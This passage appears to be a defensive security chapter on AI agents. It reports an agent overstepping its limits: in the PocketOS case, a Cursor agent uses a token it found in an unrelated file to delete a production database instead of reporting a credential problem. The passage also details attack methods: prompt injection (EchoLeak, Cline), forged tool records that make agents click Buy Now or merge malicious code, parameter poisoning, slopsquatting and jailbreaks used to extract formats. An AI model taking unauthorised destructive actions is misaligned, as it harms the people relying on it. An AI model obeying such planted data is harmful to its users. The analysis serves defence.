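The employee in the EchoLeak scenario asks Copilot about parental leave. At Cline, if Bargury's account is right, the attacker started the agent by opening an issue, and nobody at the company had to prompt it. Advising users to prompt carefully would not have helped in either case. A confirmation prompt would also have been hard to add, because Cline's agent ran unattended and Copilot's leak happened while the browser was displaying an answer.

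The attacker also didn't need to break into either agent. Cline's developers had given Claude a shell, and Microsoft built Copilot to read its users' mail. Ravia's comparison for EchoLeak amounts to Hardy's confused deputy. A check on Copilot's permission to open a file would have passed every time.

But the two cases call for different fixes. An agent that sorts bug reports can do its job without shell access. Copilot has to read mail to be useful, so its developers have to concentrate on restricting where its output can go. Willison classes EchoLeak as a case of the "lethal trifecta", his term for the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. Both attacks used a component that the developers probably didn't think of as part of the agent. The Cline attack reached the tokens through a cache that the sorting job had no reason to use, and EchoLeak sent data to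 the attacker through a Teams service for fetching web content.

Models have become harder to fool since Copilot ran on GPT-4, but newer ones still follow some planted instructions. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested five models released by early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The researchers ran OpenClaw with each model on a real virtual machine, with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. The planted instructions succeeded in 10.7% to 29.6% of the 169 test cases, depending on the model.

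Those totals combine channels with very different success rates. Every model obeyed all 15 attacks that came through group chats, where a stranger addressed the agent by name. For the most resistant model, 10.7% is 18 successes, so only three of the other 154 attacks worked, about 2%. On the weakest model, 35 of those 154 worked, about 23%. Attacks through code repositories, the closest to Cline's case, also succeeded often, but each model faced only four of them.

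## Planted facts: attacks that contain no instruction

The attacks on Cline and Copilot used planted instructions. An attacker can also plant a false fact that leads the model to cause harm while carrying out the user's own request. For example, if an employee asks an assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice, a stranger who can change the account number the model reads could redirect the payment without giving the model any instructions.

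*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls one form of this attack "agent data injection". The researchers got commercial agents to click a "Buy Now" button, run a stranger's command and merge malicious code. Each time, the agent was still doing the job its user had given it.

### A forged sender

Tool results often mix facts that a stranger can't alter with text that a stranger wrote. When an agent fetches an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, but the sender writes the body. Choi and colleagues call the address trusted data and the body untrusted data. Users rely on this difference when they tell an agent to act only on mail from the finance director, since the agent identifies that mail by its sender field.

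Only punctuation separates the two. In JSON, the format of the tool call printed earlier, quotation marks enclose each name and value, and braces enclose the whole record. An attacker can use similar punctuation in an email body to make one message look like two, with the second appearing to come from the finance director. The model may then treat the second message as genuine and use it in the user's task.

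In this attack, the model mistakes a stranger's text for a record that the mail service produced, rather than for a command, as in the injections described so far.

### Why a parser rejects the forgery

A parser is a program that reads structured text by fixed rules. If an email body contains a quotation mark, the mail tool escapes it by putting a backslash in front of it. A parser treats an escaped mark as an ordinary character, so the forged record remains part of the body however realistic it looks.

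A language model has no fixed rule for telling an escaped quotation mark from a real one. It works from patterns, and the two look much alike. Choi and colleagues tested several kinds of false punctuation on GPT-5.2. Escaped quotation marks worked in 41.8% of attempts, curly ones in 43.3%, and even dollar signs, which never mark structure in JSON, in 38.8%. The overall shape of the forgery had a larger effect. Across six models, complete forged records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose forged fields.

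SQL injection also relies on planted punctuation, but the attacker has to use the exact character that the database's parser recognises, so a developer can escape it. There is no short list of characters that are dangerous to a language model. Choi and colleagues tried stripping quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from everything a stranger could have written. This cut the attack's success rate on JSON records to 3% or less, but it also damaged web links and file paths. The models' accuracy on ordinary questions about the records fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

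### Three demonstrations

The shopping attack worked on three agents that use a web browser: Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Such an agent gives the model a numbered list of the page's text and buttons rather than the whole page, and keeps a private table that links each number to the real item. The model clicks a button by giving its number.

The user asked for a summary of the product reviews. One review contained a line that looked like an entry in the agent's numbered list of page items. It was labelled as a "Read More" button but had the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When the model selected "Read More" to finish reading, the program looked up the number and clicked "Buy Now". An attacker can work out the right number in advance because these agents number items in order. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which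 gives each item a random identifier.

The other two attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a developer asked the agent to apply a fix that a project's maintainer had suggested in a GitHub discussion. Anyone can comment there, but the agents generally refused commands from unknown users. The attacker's comment contained text that looked like a separate comment from a maintainer, recommending that the developer install a package. The agent installed it, which let the attacker run code on the developer's computer.

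In the last attack, a developer asked the agent to review a pull request and merge it if it looked good. The agent normally reads the description first and then fetches the code. The attacker's description included a forged record of that second step, showing a harmless change to a login page, so the model behaved as if it had already fetched the code. It approved the harmless change but merged the attacker's actual change, which put a malicious script on the page. Contestants in Uchibeke's payment game had used the same trick when they wrote fake approvals into their own messages, but here the forgery was in a pull request that the developer had asked the agent to review.

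An attacker needs to know what the agent's records look like. Anyone can inspect the output or code of tools that run on the user's computer. The merge attack imitated records of tool calls, which are harder to see because the AI companies assemble them on their own servers. The researchers used jailbreaks to make the models reveal the format.

The researchers informed all the vendors before publication. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, while Nanobrowser had not replied. Woohyuk Choi later told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid but that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". Nobody has publicly reported a criminal using the technique. In *Agent Data Injection*, a short undated post, Choi adds that the shopping attack still works with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

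### What the approval prompts showed

All the coding agents asked for permission before running a command or merging code, and Claude in Chrome asked before clicking. These requests gave the user little chance of noticing the attack.

Claude in Chrome's approval prompt showed the website but not the button. Claude Code showed the installation command and a note that the package was "suggested by maintainer". The model had written that note after misreading the comment, so a user who read it carefully would have been more likely to approve. The prompt before the merge showed only the command and the pull request number, and the reasoning on the screen described the forged change.

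In each case, the correct information was available outside the model. The browser agent's table linked the number to "Buy Now", so its prompt could have shown the user the button's real label. GitHub's records contained the comment's real author. If the program had filled in these details, the user could have checked the model's description against them.

Choi and colleagues point out that a developer could catch the merge attack by rechecking the pull request outside the agent, but that this would defeat the purpose of an automated review. They are right about the code, which takes time to read, but checking the author's name takes a few seconds and can be done by a program.

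### Success rates and defences

For the commercial products, the researchers report that the attacks worked but not how often. Their success rates come from two separate tests.

The JSON figures above come from a test that gave six models a tool result containing a forgery and asked a simple question, such as who had written the first comment. On lists of web-page items, success rates ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. This set was synthetic and had only 45 cases, so the differences between models are approximate.

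The other test used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where agents handle email, chat, bank payments and travel bookings. An agent running on GPT-5.2 faced 108 data injections and 935 ordinary planted instructions. With no extra defence, 49.1% of the data injections succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the planted instructions.

Timing partly explains that gap. AgentDojo's planted instructions date from 2024, and companies have since trained their models to resist such text, whereas the data injections were new. The comparison is good evidence that this training doesn't carry over to forged data, but further training might narrow the gap. The 49.1% also includes cases where the agent only gave the user a false answer, so it overstates how often the agent took a harmful action.

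Existing defences did poorly for much the same reason. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter that looks for planted instructions, flagged 326 of the 935 ordinary attacks and none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck, a model that compares an agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108, understandably, since the actions did match the request. It referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the forged data as the reason for only one. Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls by written policies, reduced the success rate to 22.2%.

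Only the strictest version of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from, stopped every attack. With it, the agent completed 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without any defence.

Choi and colleagues also tried a method that uses fewer resources, based on the random identifiers in Atlas. The program adds a new random code to the name of every field, and the model has to ignore fields that lack it. The attack success rate fell to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved lists. If an attacker added a false transaction to an account history and the user asked for the total, the agent counted the false entry even though its code was wrong.

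### Poisoned parameters

Some attacks don't need a forged record. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies parameter poisoning, in which the agent calls the right tool but takes an argument, such as a recipient or an amount, from text that an attacker controls. In the paper's example, a user asks for a bank transfer. The payee's protected record contains the correct account number, but the agent uses one that the attacker supplied elsewhere. A model could make this mistake even if it knew who wrote the attacker's text.

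They built 144 test cases in the AgentDojo environment and ran each with and without the planted text. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 93.06% of cases on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and in 57.64% on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Stronger models may resist the attack better. Six existing defences left success rates of 39.58% to 79.17% on Qwen, and on GPT-4o the attack succeeded more often with two of them than with no defence. CaMeL again stopped nearly all attacks, allowing one in 144 on Qwen, but the agent completed less than half of its ordinary tasks.

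A fixed rule such as "never take an account number from an email" would block many of these attacks, but it would also block the payment when a user asks the agent to pay an account given in an email. AuthorityFlow, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, therefore decides for each request which sources may determine which arguments. If a user wants directions to a restaurant, the destination may come from the address in the restaurant's listing but not from a customer's review. Before the tool call runs, AuthorityFlow traces each argument to its source and blocks the call unless that source is allowed to set the argument and supports its value.

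On Qwen, this reduced successful attacks to 9.03%, or 13 of the 144 cases, but also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 90.28% to 82.64%. The check on the source accounted for most of the reduction in attacks, and without it the success rate rose to 62.50%. When the researchers replaced the task-specific rules with fixed levels of trust, security hardly changed, but the agent completed only 59.72% of ordinary tasks.

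One weakness of AuthorityFlow is that a language model decides which source may set which argument. The attack success rate rose to 24.31% when Llama-3.3-70B made those decisions instead of Qwen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model in this role needs to become more robust, since an attacker could try to mislead it too.

### Injection or model error?

Agent data injection fits the definition of indirect injection given earlier, which doesn't require the planted text to be an instruction. Choi and colleagues also classify their attack as indirect injection, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of attack techniques, lists fake tool results as a form of prompt injection.

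Others reserve the term "prompt injection" for attacks that contain instructions. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) defines it as planting instructions, although the paper's classification has a category for attacks that change only a tool's arguments or the agent's output. In August 2026, Willison accepted a reader's objection that an exploit he had described wasn't classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed a malicious instruction. He called it a "confused environment attack" instead.

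The disagreement is understandable because the failure looks like model error. In the log of the shopping attack, a model misreads a list of buttons, and models also misread records when there is no attack. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, the six models incorrectly answered 15% to 19% of questions about JSON records that contained no forgery. An engineer would record the attack as a model error unless they traced the mistake to a particular review and noticed that its text imitated the agent's own format.

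Parameter poisoning is also hard to distinguish from ordinary fraud. If a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends new bank details, an accountant might pay the wrong account just as an agent would. The email comes from the supplier's real address, so a check on its source would pass.

For an engineer choosing a safeguard, how the failure is labeled may matter less than whether the safeguard depends on finding a hostile instruction. A filter that looks for such instructions will miss both a comment falsely attributed to a maintainer and a model's mistake about who wrote a comment. A program that checks the author's name on GitHub before running the command would catch either one.

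## Hallucination: software packages that do not exist

A package hallucination begins when a model names a software package that doesn't exist, whereas the attacks described so far began with something an attacker wrote. An attacker who can predict the invented name can publish a harmful package under it and wait for an agent to install it.

### From an invented name to a stranger's code

Programmers build on packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone with an email address can publish a package on either registry, under almost any name that isn't already taken.

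Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a program that extracts tables from PDF files. The model writes code that depends on a package with a plausible name, then makes a tool call to install it. The package manager, the program that fetches packages, requests exactly that name from the registry. If nobody has published a package under that name, the registry returns an error and the agent tries something else. If somebody has, the package manager downloads whatever that person uploaded and may run its setup script with the agent's access.

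When a model invents a package name, the outcome depends on what the registry contains. The security company Trend Micro describes a harmless case in which a coding agent invented a Python package and the installation failed because PyPI had nothing under that name.

Security researchers call the attack slopsquatting. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented it in 2023, before it had that name. Nesbitt recalls in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) that Seth Larson suggested the word while the two were discussing how a registry's log of failed requests would show which invented names were most worth taking.

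### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models invent packages. They had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, then looked for packages that didn't exist. On average, commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the packages they named, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 distinct invented names.

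Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are now mainly useful for comparison. The figures also count package names in generated code, and nobody installed any packages.

### The 2026 re-test

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same set of about 40,000 questions to five newer models. Half the questions came from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half. Each model answered each question once, which produced 199,840 answers. Churilov extracted the packages that the answers installed or imported and looked up each doubtful name in the live registries, using two methods on two occasions. A name counted as invented if no such package existed when the model produced it.

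| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, is no longer far behind the commercial ones. All five models invented Python packages more often than JavaScript ones, whereas in 2024 the rate was higher for JavaScript.

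These figures come from the fourth version of the paper. Earlier versions reported 4.62% to 6.10%, which other pages still repeat. Most of the correction concerns Python packages whose name in code differs from their name in the registry. For example, a program that uses `opencv-python` imports it as `cv2`, so a counter that searches for a package called `cv2` can mistake correct code for a hallucination.

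*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found a related flaw in earlier methods, which counted modules as invented when they come with the programming language and so appear in no registry. For Python, this raised the measured hallucination rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked for the same error and found no cases in his data.

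Churilov concludes that the newer models are level with the best commercial models of 2024, but he compares his corrected rates with 2024 rates that were not corrected in the same way. His uncorrected rates are more comparable, and some are above the 2024 commercial average of 5.2% while others are below it. Neither comparison shows a clear improvement, despite two years of better models. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates lower than they would be on unseen questions.

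### Names that several models invent

An attacker has to register a name before the victim's model produces it, so the names that models produce repeatedly are the most useful to attackers. All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 on PyPI and 16 on npm. Four of the npm names are in a section of the registry that one organisation controls, so no outsider can register them, and PyPI's rules block some of the PyPI names. An attacker who registered one of the remaining names could reach users of all five models.

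At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware that the registries removed. Churilov calls such names natural targets for attackers. This seems right for the ten on PyPI if they are available again, but npm has put its own placeholder packages under the other 13, so no one else can use them.

Churilov also found that, after about six months, people had registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 names that were available when the models invented them. One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and he didn't inspect the other 22. Researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from getting them, so a registration alone isn't evidence of an attack.

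He had mistakenly uploaded his list of names shared by all the models, so it was public for most of that time. People registered the published names no more often than the others, but the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

### How many bad installs to expect

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 coding tasks, each of which involves installing one package that the model names from memory. If the model invents 4% of those names, a round figure within Churilov's range, the agents will try to install a nonexistent package about 400 times. How many of those attempts install malware depends on which of the invented names attackers have registered.

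| What attackers have registered | Share of the 400 attempts that install malware | Expected bad installs |
|---|---|---|
| Malware under one of the 2,282 names, as Churilov confirmed | 0.04% | 0.2 |
| Malware under all 25 names that people registered | 1.1% | 4 |
| Malware under all 100 shared names outside the controlled section of npm | 40% | 160 |

The first two rows assume that the registered names come up as often as any other invented name. The third row uses the actual frequency of the shared names, which made up 2,551 of the 6,363 invented mentions in the study. The third row is an upper limit because PyPI blocks some of the shared names.

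All three rows assume that nothing checks a package before the agent installs it, and that agents invent names as often as models answering single questions. An agent that looks things up first may invent fewer. Switching from the worst of the five models to the best would reduce the estimate by little more than a quarter, while attackers' choices change it several hundredfold. A hallucination rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many harmful installs to expect.

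### The spread of react-codeshift

A single hallucinated package name can affect many users once someone saves it in a file that agents read. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one such name, react-codeshift, to 17 October 2025, when somebody added 47 skills written by a language model to a public GitHub repository. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. At least two of the 47 included an instruction to run react-codeshift with npx, a command that downloads and runs an npm package in one step.

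The package had never existed. Its name looks like a blend of jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools for updating old code.

Other people then copied the skills. About 100 repositories were direct copies of the original, one user put the files into more than 30 repositories, and someone translated them into Japanese. On 14 January 2026, Eriksen registered the name with an empty package so that nobody could misuse it. By then, 237 repositories contained the command, though none was a major project. They all go back to the same source, so they are evidence that people carelessly copied one hallucination.

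The new package had about 74 downloads on its first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. According to Eriksen, automated mirrors and security scanners usually download a new package 60 to 100 times on the first day and then stop. He concludes that the 12 later downloads came from agents following the skills.

That is plausible, but a download count doesn't show who or what made the request. A developer typing the command by hand or another researcher curious about the name would also have added to the total. The count also doesn't show whether a person approved the download, although npx prompts for approval by default. It does show that someone or something was still fetching the package after the usual first-day traffic, so an attacker who had registered it first might have had a few victims.

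Only the model that wrote the skills had hallucinated. An agent that later ran the command was following instructions its user had installed, so a test of how often that agent invents packages would have missed the problem. Attackers can also write malicious skills that steer a coding agent towards packages of their choice, as *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes. This is an indirect injection.

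### HalluSquatting

Models also invent addresses for GitHub repositories and names for skills. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* and called the resulting attack "adversarial hallusquatting".

Users who ask an agent to copy a GitHub project usually give only the project's name. The command also requires the owner's name, so the model has to supply one. Spira and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for the command to copy each of 15 projects, 100 times per project. The models gave the wrong owner in 0.9% of answers for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018, and in 92.4% for ten popular projects created in 2025. The researchers attribute the difference to training data, because most of the newer projects appeared after the models' training had ended.

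An attacker could not have used most of those wrong answers. Many named a real but unrelated GitHub user, and others contained a placeholder such as "username". But in 27% of the answers about newer projects, the owner's name was available for anyone to register.

In tests, the command-line version of the coding agent Cursor found the right project in 93.4% of runs when it searched the web first and in 0.9% when it didn't. It skipped the search in about a third of runs, and whether it searched depended partly on the wording of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told to "clone" one project but searched in 80% of runs when asked to print the command for cloning it, while Gemini 3 Flash did roughly the reverse.

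Copying a repository doesn't normally run the code inside it, so the attack needs a second step, an indirect injection in the repository's text. Spira and colleagues tried the full attack on six coding assistants, with 20 trials for each version. Both steps succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials. They used a single project for which the models' wrong answer was unusually predictable, so the rates for other projects may well be lower.

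*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) tested the agent OpenClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 14 skills chosen because their names were easy to get wrong, often because the title shown to users differed from the name needed to install them. The agent chose an unregistered name in 127 of 140 installations. Given how the skills were chosen, this result shows how reliably an agent can repeat such a mistake, not how often it makes one. The paper also found that models often invent the same names. In one of its experiments, an attacker who registered the 500 most common invented skill names would have covered 57% of the invented recommendations.

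For ethical reasons, Spira and colleagues put only harmless copies on the public platforms and added the hostile content on their own machines, so they didn't test whether GitHub or ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw's skills, would catch that content. ClawHub replied that its automated reviews block malicious releases and that it was considering reserving the riskiest names. GitHub saw no security risk in letting people create repositories under unclaimed names, and Anthropic and OpenAI considered the report outside the scope of their bug-bounty programmes.

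### Why checking that a package exists is not enough

The simplest safeguard, looking a package up in the registry before installing it, fails once an attacker has registered the hallucinated name, because the lookup then succeeds. While the name is unregistered, the lookup is redundant because the install command would fail anyway. Spracklen and colleagues pointed this out in 2024.

A lookup is more useful earlier, when someone writes or reviews a file that others will reuse. A lookup in October 2025, before anyone copied the skills, would have shown that react-codeshift did not exist. Eriksen advises checking who published a package as well as whether it exists.

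In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector for small models that people run on their own computers. It first checks whether the package the model named exists on PyPI. If it does, a classifier uses the package's name and registry entry to predict whether it looks genuine. When the detector flags a package, the model tries again, and if that fails, a larger model takes over.

The system eventually produced code that its detector considered clean for 76% of 300 requests. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, never ran out of attempts on some routine groups of tasks, but it did on 73% of the requests most likely to provoke an invented name. The larger model succeeded on only 14 of the 85 failed requests passed to it. Both models belong to the Llama family and often invented the same names, so Raj and Sahu recommend a backup from a different family.

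They also report that 90 of the 179 flags concerned names already on PyPI, which an existence check would have passed. They call these packages squats or low-quality lookalikes, but they hadn't audited them all. The name `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90, and Python code correctly uses `PIL` to import the real package Pillow. The flag is still useful if an agent tries to install `pil`, because the agent would get whatever is registered under that name. But it isn't evidence that the model invented anything or that an attacker was involved.

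The classifier did no better than a rule that checked only whether the registry entry listed any maintainers and a GitHub link. An attacker could add a link in minutes, and Raj and Sahu didn't test the detector against one who tried. The rule may also flag legitimate new packages with sparse entries.

Another option is to give the model information about real packages before it answers. Djire and colleagues tried this with eight small open models and four programming languages, and the rate of invented packages fell in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. When the researchers put made-up names into the requests, the rate rose by up to 45 percentage points. This is a serious weakness because files such as the react-codeshift skills also put made-up names into the context.

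### Approved lists, pinned versions and isolated installs

An approved list lets the agent install only packages that someone has already reviewed. It blocks an invented name whether or not an attacker has registered it, and doesn't depend on recognising malware. However, a developer who needs an unlisted package has to wait for a review. The reviewer also has to examine the package itself, because both an invented name and the agent's explanation for needing it will sound plausible.

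The list has to specify the registry as well as the name, because an untrusted registry can offer a harmful package under an approved name. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that coding agents following a project's setup instructions installed packages from untrusted registries almost unconditionally. The company therefore has to enforce the list in the package manager or on the network, where the agent can't change it.

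Pinning means recording the exact version of each package a project uses, usually with a fingerprint of its contents, so that later installs fetch the same files. Pinning an earlier version of Cline's command-line tool would have protected a project from the unauthorised release in February. But pinning doesn't help the first time an agent adds an invented package, because the record will then contain the attacker's version and every later install will install it. To stop that, the developer has to prevent the agent from adding entries to the record without review.

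An isolated install runs on a temporary machine or in a container (a walled-off part of a computer) that stores no passwords and has little network access. The attacker's code still runs, but it can steal or damage less. Valuable data also has to be kept out of the isolated environment. Spira and colleagues carried out their full attack on NanoClaw, an assistant that runs in a container, and took the user's conversation from it. NanoClaw's developers replied that this was expected, since their design protects the host computer but not the data inside the container.

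The isolation used during installation also ends when the developer puts the finished program into use. If the program still depends on the attacker's package, the package's code will run again on the company's servers or its customers' computers, with whatever access the program has there.

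## Model error: the PocketOS database deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. No attacker was involved. The token, web address and storage volume in the model's request all existed, so it hadn't invented a name, as models do in package hallucination.

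Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. Railway, which hosted the database, has confirmed the request and the kind of token the agent used.

### Nine seconds

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the product where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with a login detail. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk hosted by Railway, instead of reporting the problem.

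To do that, the agent needed a Railway token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent sent Railway a request containing the token and the volume's identifier. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database that customers were using, along with its attached backups. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

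It isn't clear how an agent working in staging came to delete a production volume. The agent may have picked the wrong identifier, or the two environments may have shared a volume. Nobody has published the agent's log.

Cursor's safeguard against deleting files covers only the editor's built-in tools, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*. Shell commands, such as the one the PocketOS agent ran, bypass it. To control those, users have to make Cursor ask before each command or allow only commands on a list. Crane doesn't say which setting PocketOS used, so the agent's command may have run without anyone having a chance to approve it.

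### Two days without recent data

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, PocketOS had restored its most recent usable backup, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

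Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* both describe a 30-hour outage. The figure seems to come from Crane's post, which he wrote 30 hours after the deletion. The service was running again on the old backup by then, so the outage was probably shorter, but three months of data stayed missing for about two days.

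Reports also differ on how much data was recovered. Techzine says PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data again. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports a recovery "apparently in full".

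The timing probably explains the difference. Techzine's version matches what Crane wrote on Saturday, while Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. (Leib calls Sunday the day after the incident, but it was two days after.) A small amount of data may still be missing, because PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) says that Railway recovered "a more recent backup", which might not include the last changes before the deletion. Neither company has published a comparison of the data before the deletion and after the recovery.

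The restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in touch. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, and these had survived. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. A usable copy existed throughout the weekend, and much of the disruption came from the time it took to find and restore it.

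### The "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it was given. PC Gamer concluded that the AI had knowingly broken its guidelines.

The reply can't support that conclusion. The model generated it after the deletion, in response to Crane's demand for an explanation. A model is likely to answer such a demand by admitting fault, whatever process led to the earlier tool call. Futurism also warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself.

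Some parts of the reply can be checked without trusting the model. For instance, the log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. Crane says the rules the agent quoted are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own company's.

But the rule against destructive commands, as quoted in the agent's reply, concerns git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent didn't use git to delete the volume. A careful engineer would apply the rule anyway, since deleting a production disk is worse than anything it lists, and the agent makes the same argument in its reply. We can't tell from the reply whether the model was applying the rule that broadly before it made the call.

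Crane concludes that instructions in a prompt are "advisory, not enforcing", as they were in Freysa's case. A filter in Cursor that blocked only the git commands named in the rule would also have let this request through.

### Why one wrong guess cost so much

If the reply is correct about the guess, the agent made a mistake that many developers could make. Several conditions at PocketOS and Railway made it expensive:

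| Condition | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|
| A Railway token was in a file the agent could read | The agent could not have used that token to delete anything |
| The token worked across the whole account | Railway would have refused a staging-only token for a production volume |
| The request deleted the volume at once | PocketOS could have undone the deletion |
| The volume's backups disappeared with it | PocketOS could have restored a recent copy itself |
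| PocketOS's newest separate backup was three months old | The company would have lost less data while it waited for Railway |

Crane put more blame on Railway than on Cursor, because Railway's design affected all its customers. He later conceded that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer", PC Gamer reports. When critics said he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age.

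That distinction offers little protection in practice, because an agent that runs commands under a developer's account can usually read whatever files the developer can read. Leaving the token in one of those files exposed PocketOS to the same potential damage as giving it to the agent directly.

Crane and Railway also disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane says every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, including tokens tied to a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's process for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Those narrower tokens restrict where a token works. Crane wanted one that could only manage domains, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention such a token. A token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

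### What Railway changed

Railway already delayed deletions made from its dashboard by 48 hours, during which a customer could undo them. The agent had used an older route that skipped the delay. Railway has now applied the same delay to that route and also delays the deletion of backups. It said in a forum thread, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, that it was also separating backups from volumes. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers choose a token's access.

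He writes that the issue "can't happen moving forward". This may be true of instant volume deletion, but an agent can also destroy data without deleting the volume. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had accidentally deleted part of a database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of the volume itself.

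The delay also helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed within minutes because customers used the database constantly. If an agent deleted a less busy volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours would end on Sunday afternoon, before anyone returned to work.

Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a separate Railway service that gives them short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. He says this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The service removes the danger of a forgotten token on the disk, but an agent can still choose the wrong tool from a fixed set, even one as small as the three tools in the invoice example, or use the right tool on the wrong target.

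Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

### Four kinds of model error

Claude Opus 4.6 was among the strongest models available, so it is a poor fit for "poorly-performing model", one of the triggers OWASP lists for excessive agency. Crane expected to be told that he should have used a better model, and answered that he was already paying for Anthropic's flagship. Applying the label just because the model failed on this occasion would not explain the failure, since any model that fails could be described the same way.

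It is more useful to ask what kind of mistake the model made, because different mistakes need different remedies.

Low ability means the model can't do the task even when the request is clear and the model has the facts it needs. It might add a column of figures wrongly or write a command that doesn't do what the user asked. The obvious remedy is a stronger model.

A vague request may not give even a very capable model the information it needs. The employee who asked for someone to "clear out the 2025 invoices" knew which entries to remove but didn't specify them. The model has to ask, or the user has to be more specific.

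An unchecked assumption is about something the model could have looked up. At PocketOS, the agent could have checked which environment the volume belonged to and what else depended on it. If the agent had written that the volume held only test data, that would have been a hallucination.

Overreach means taking an action that the user hasn't authorised, and it can happen even when the model's assumptions are all true. If the volume had contained only test data, the agent would still have deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, using a token that PocketOS had created for another purpose. Looking up the volume would have saved the production database but wouldn't have corrected the overreach.

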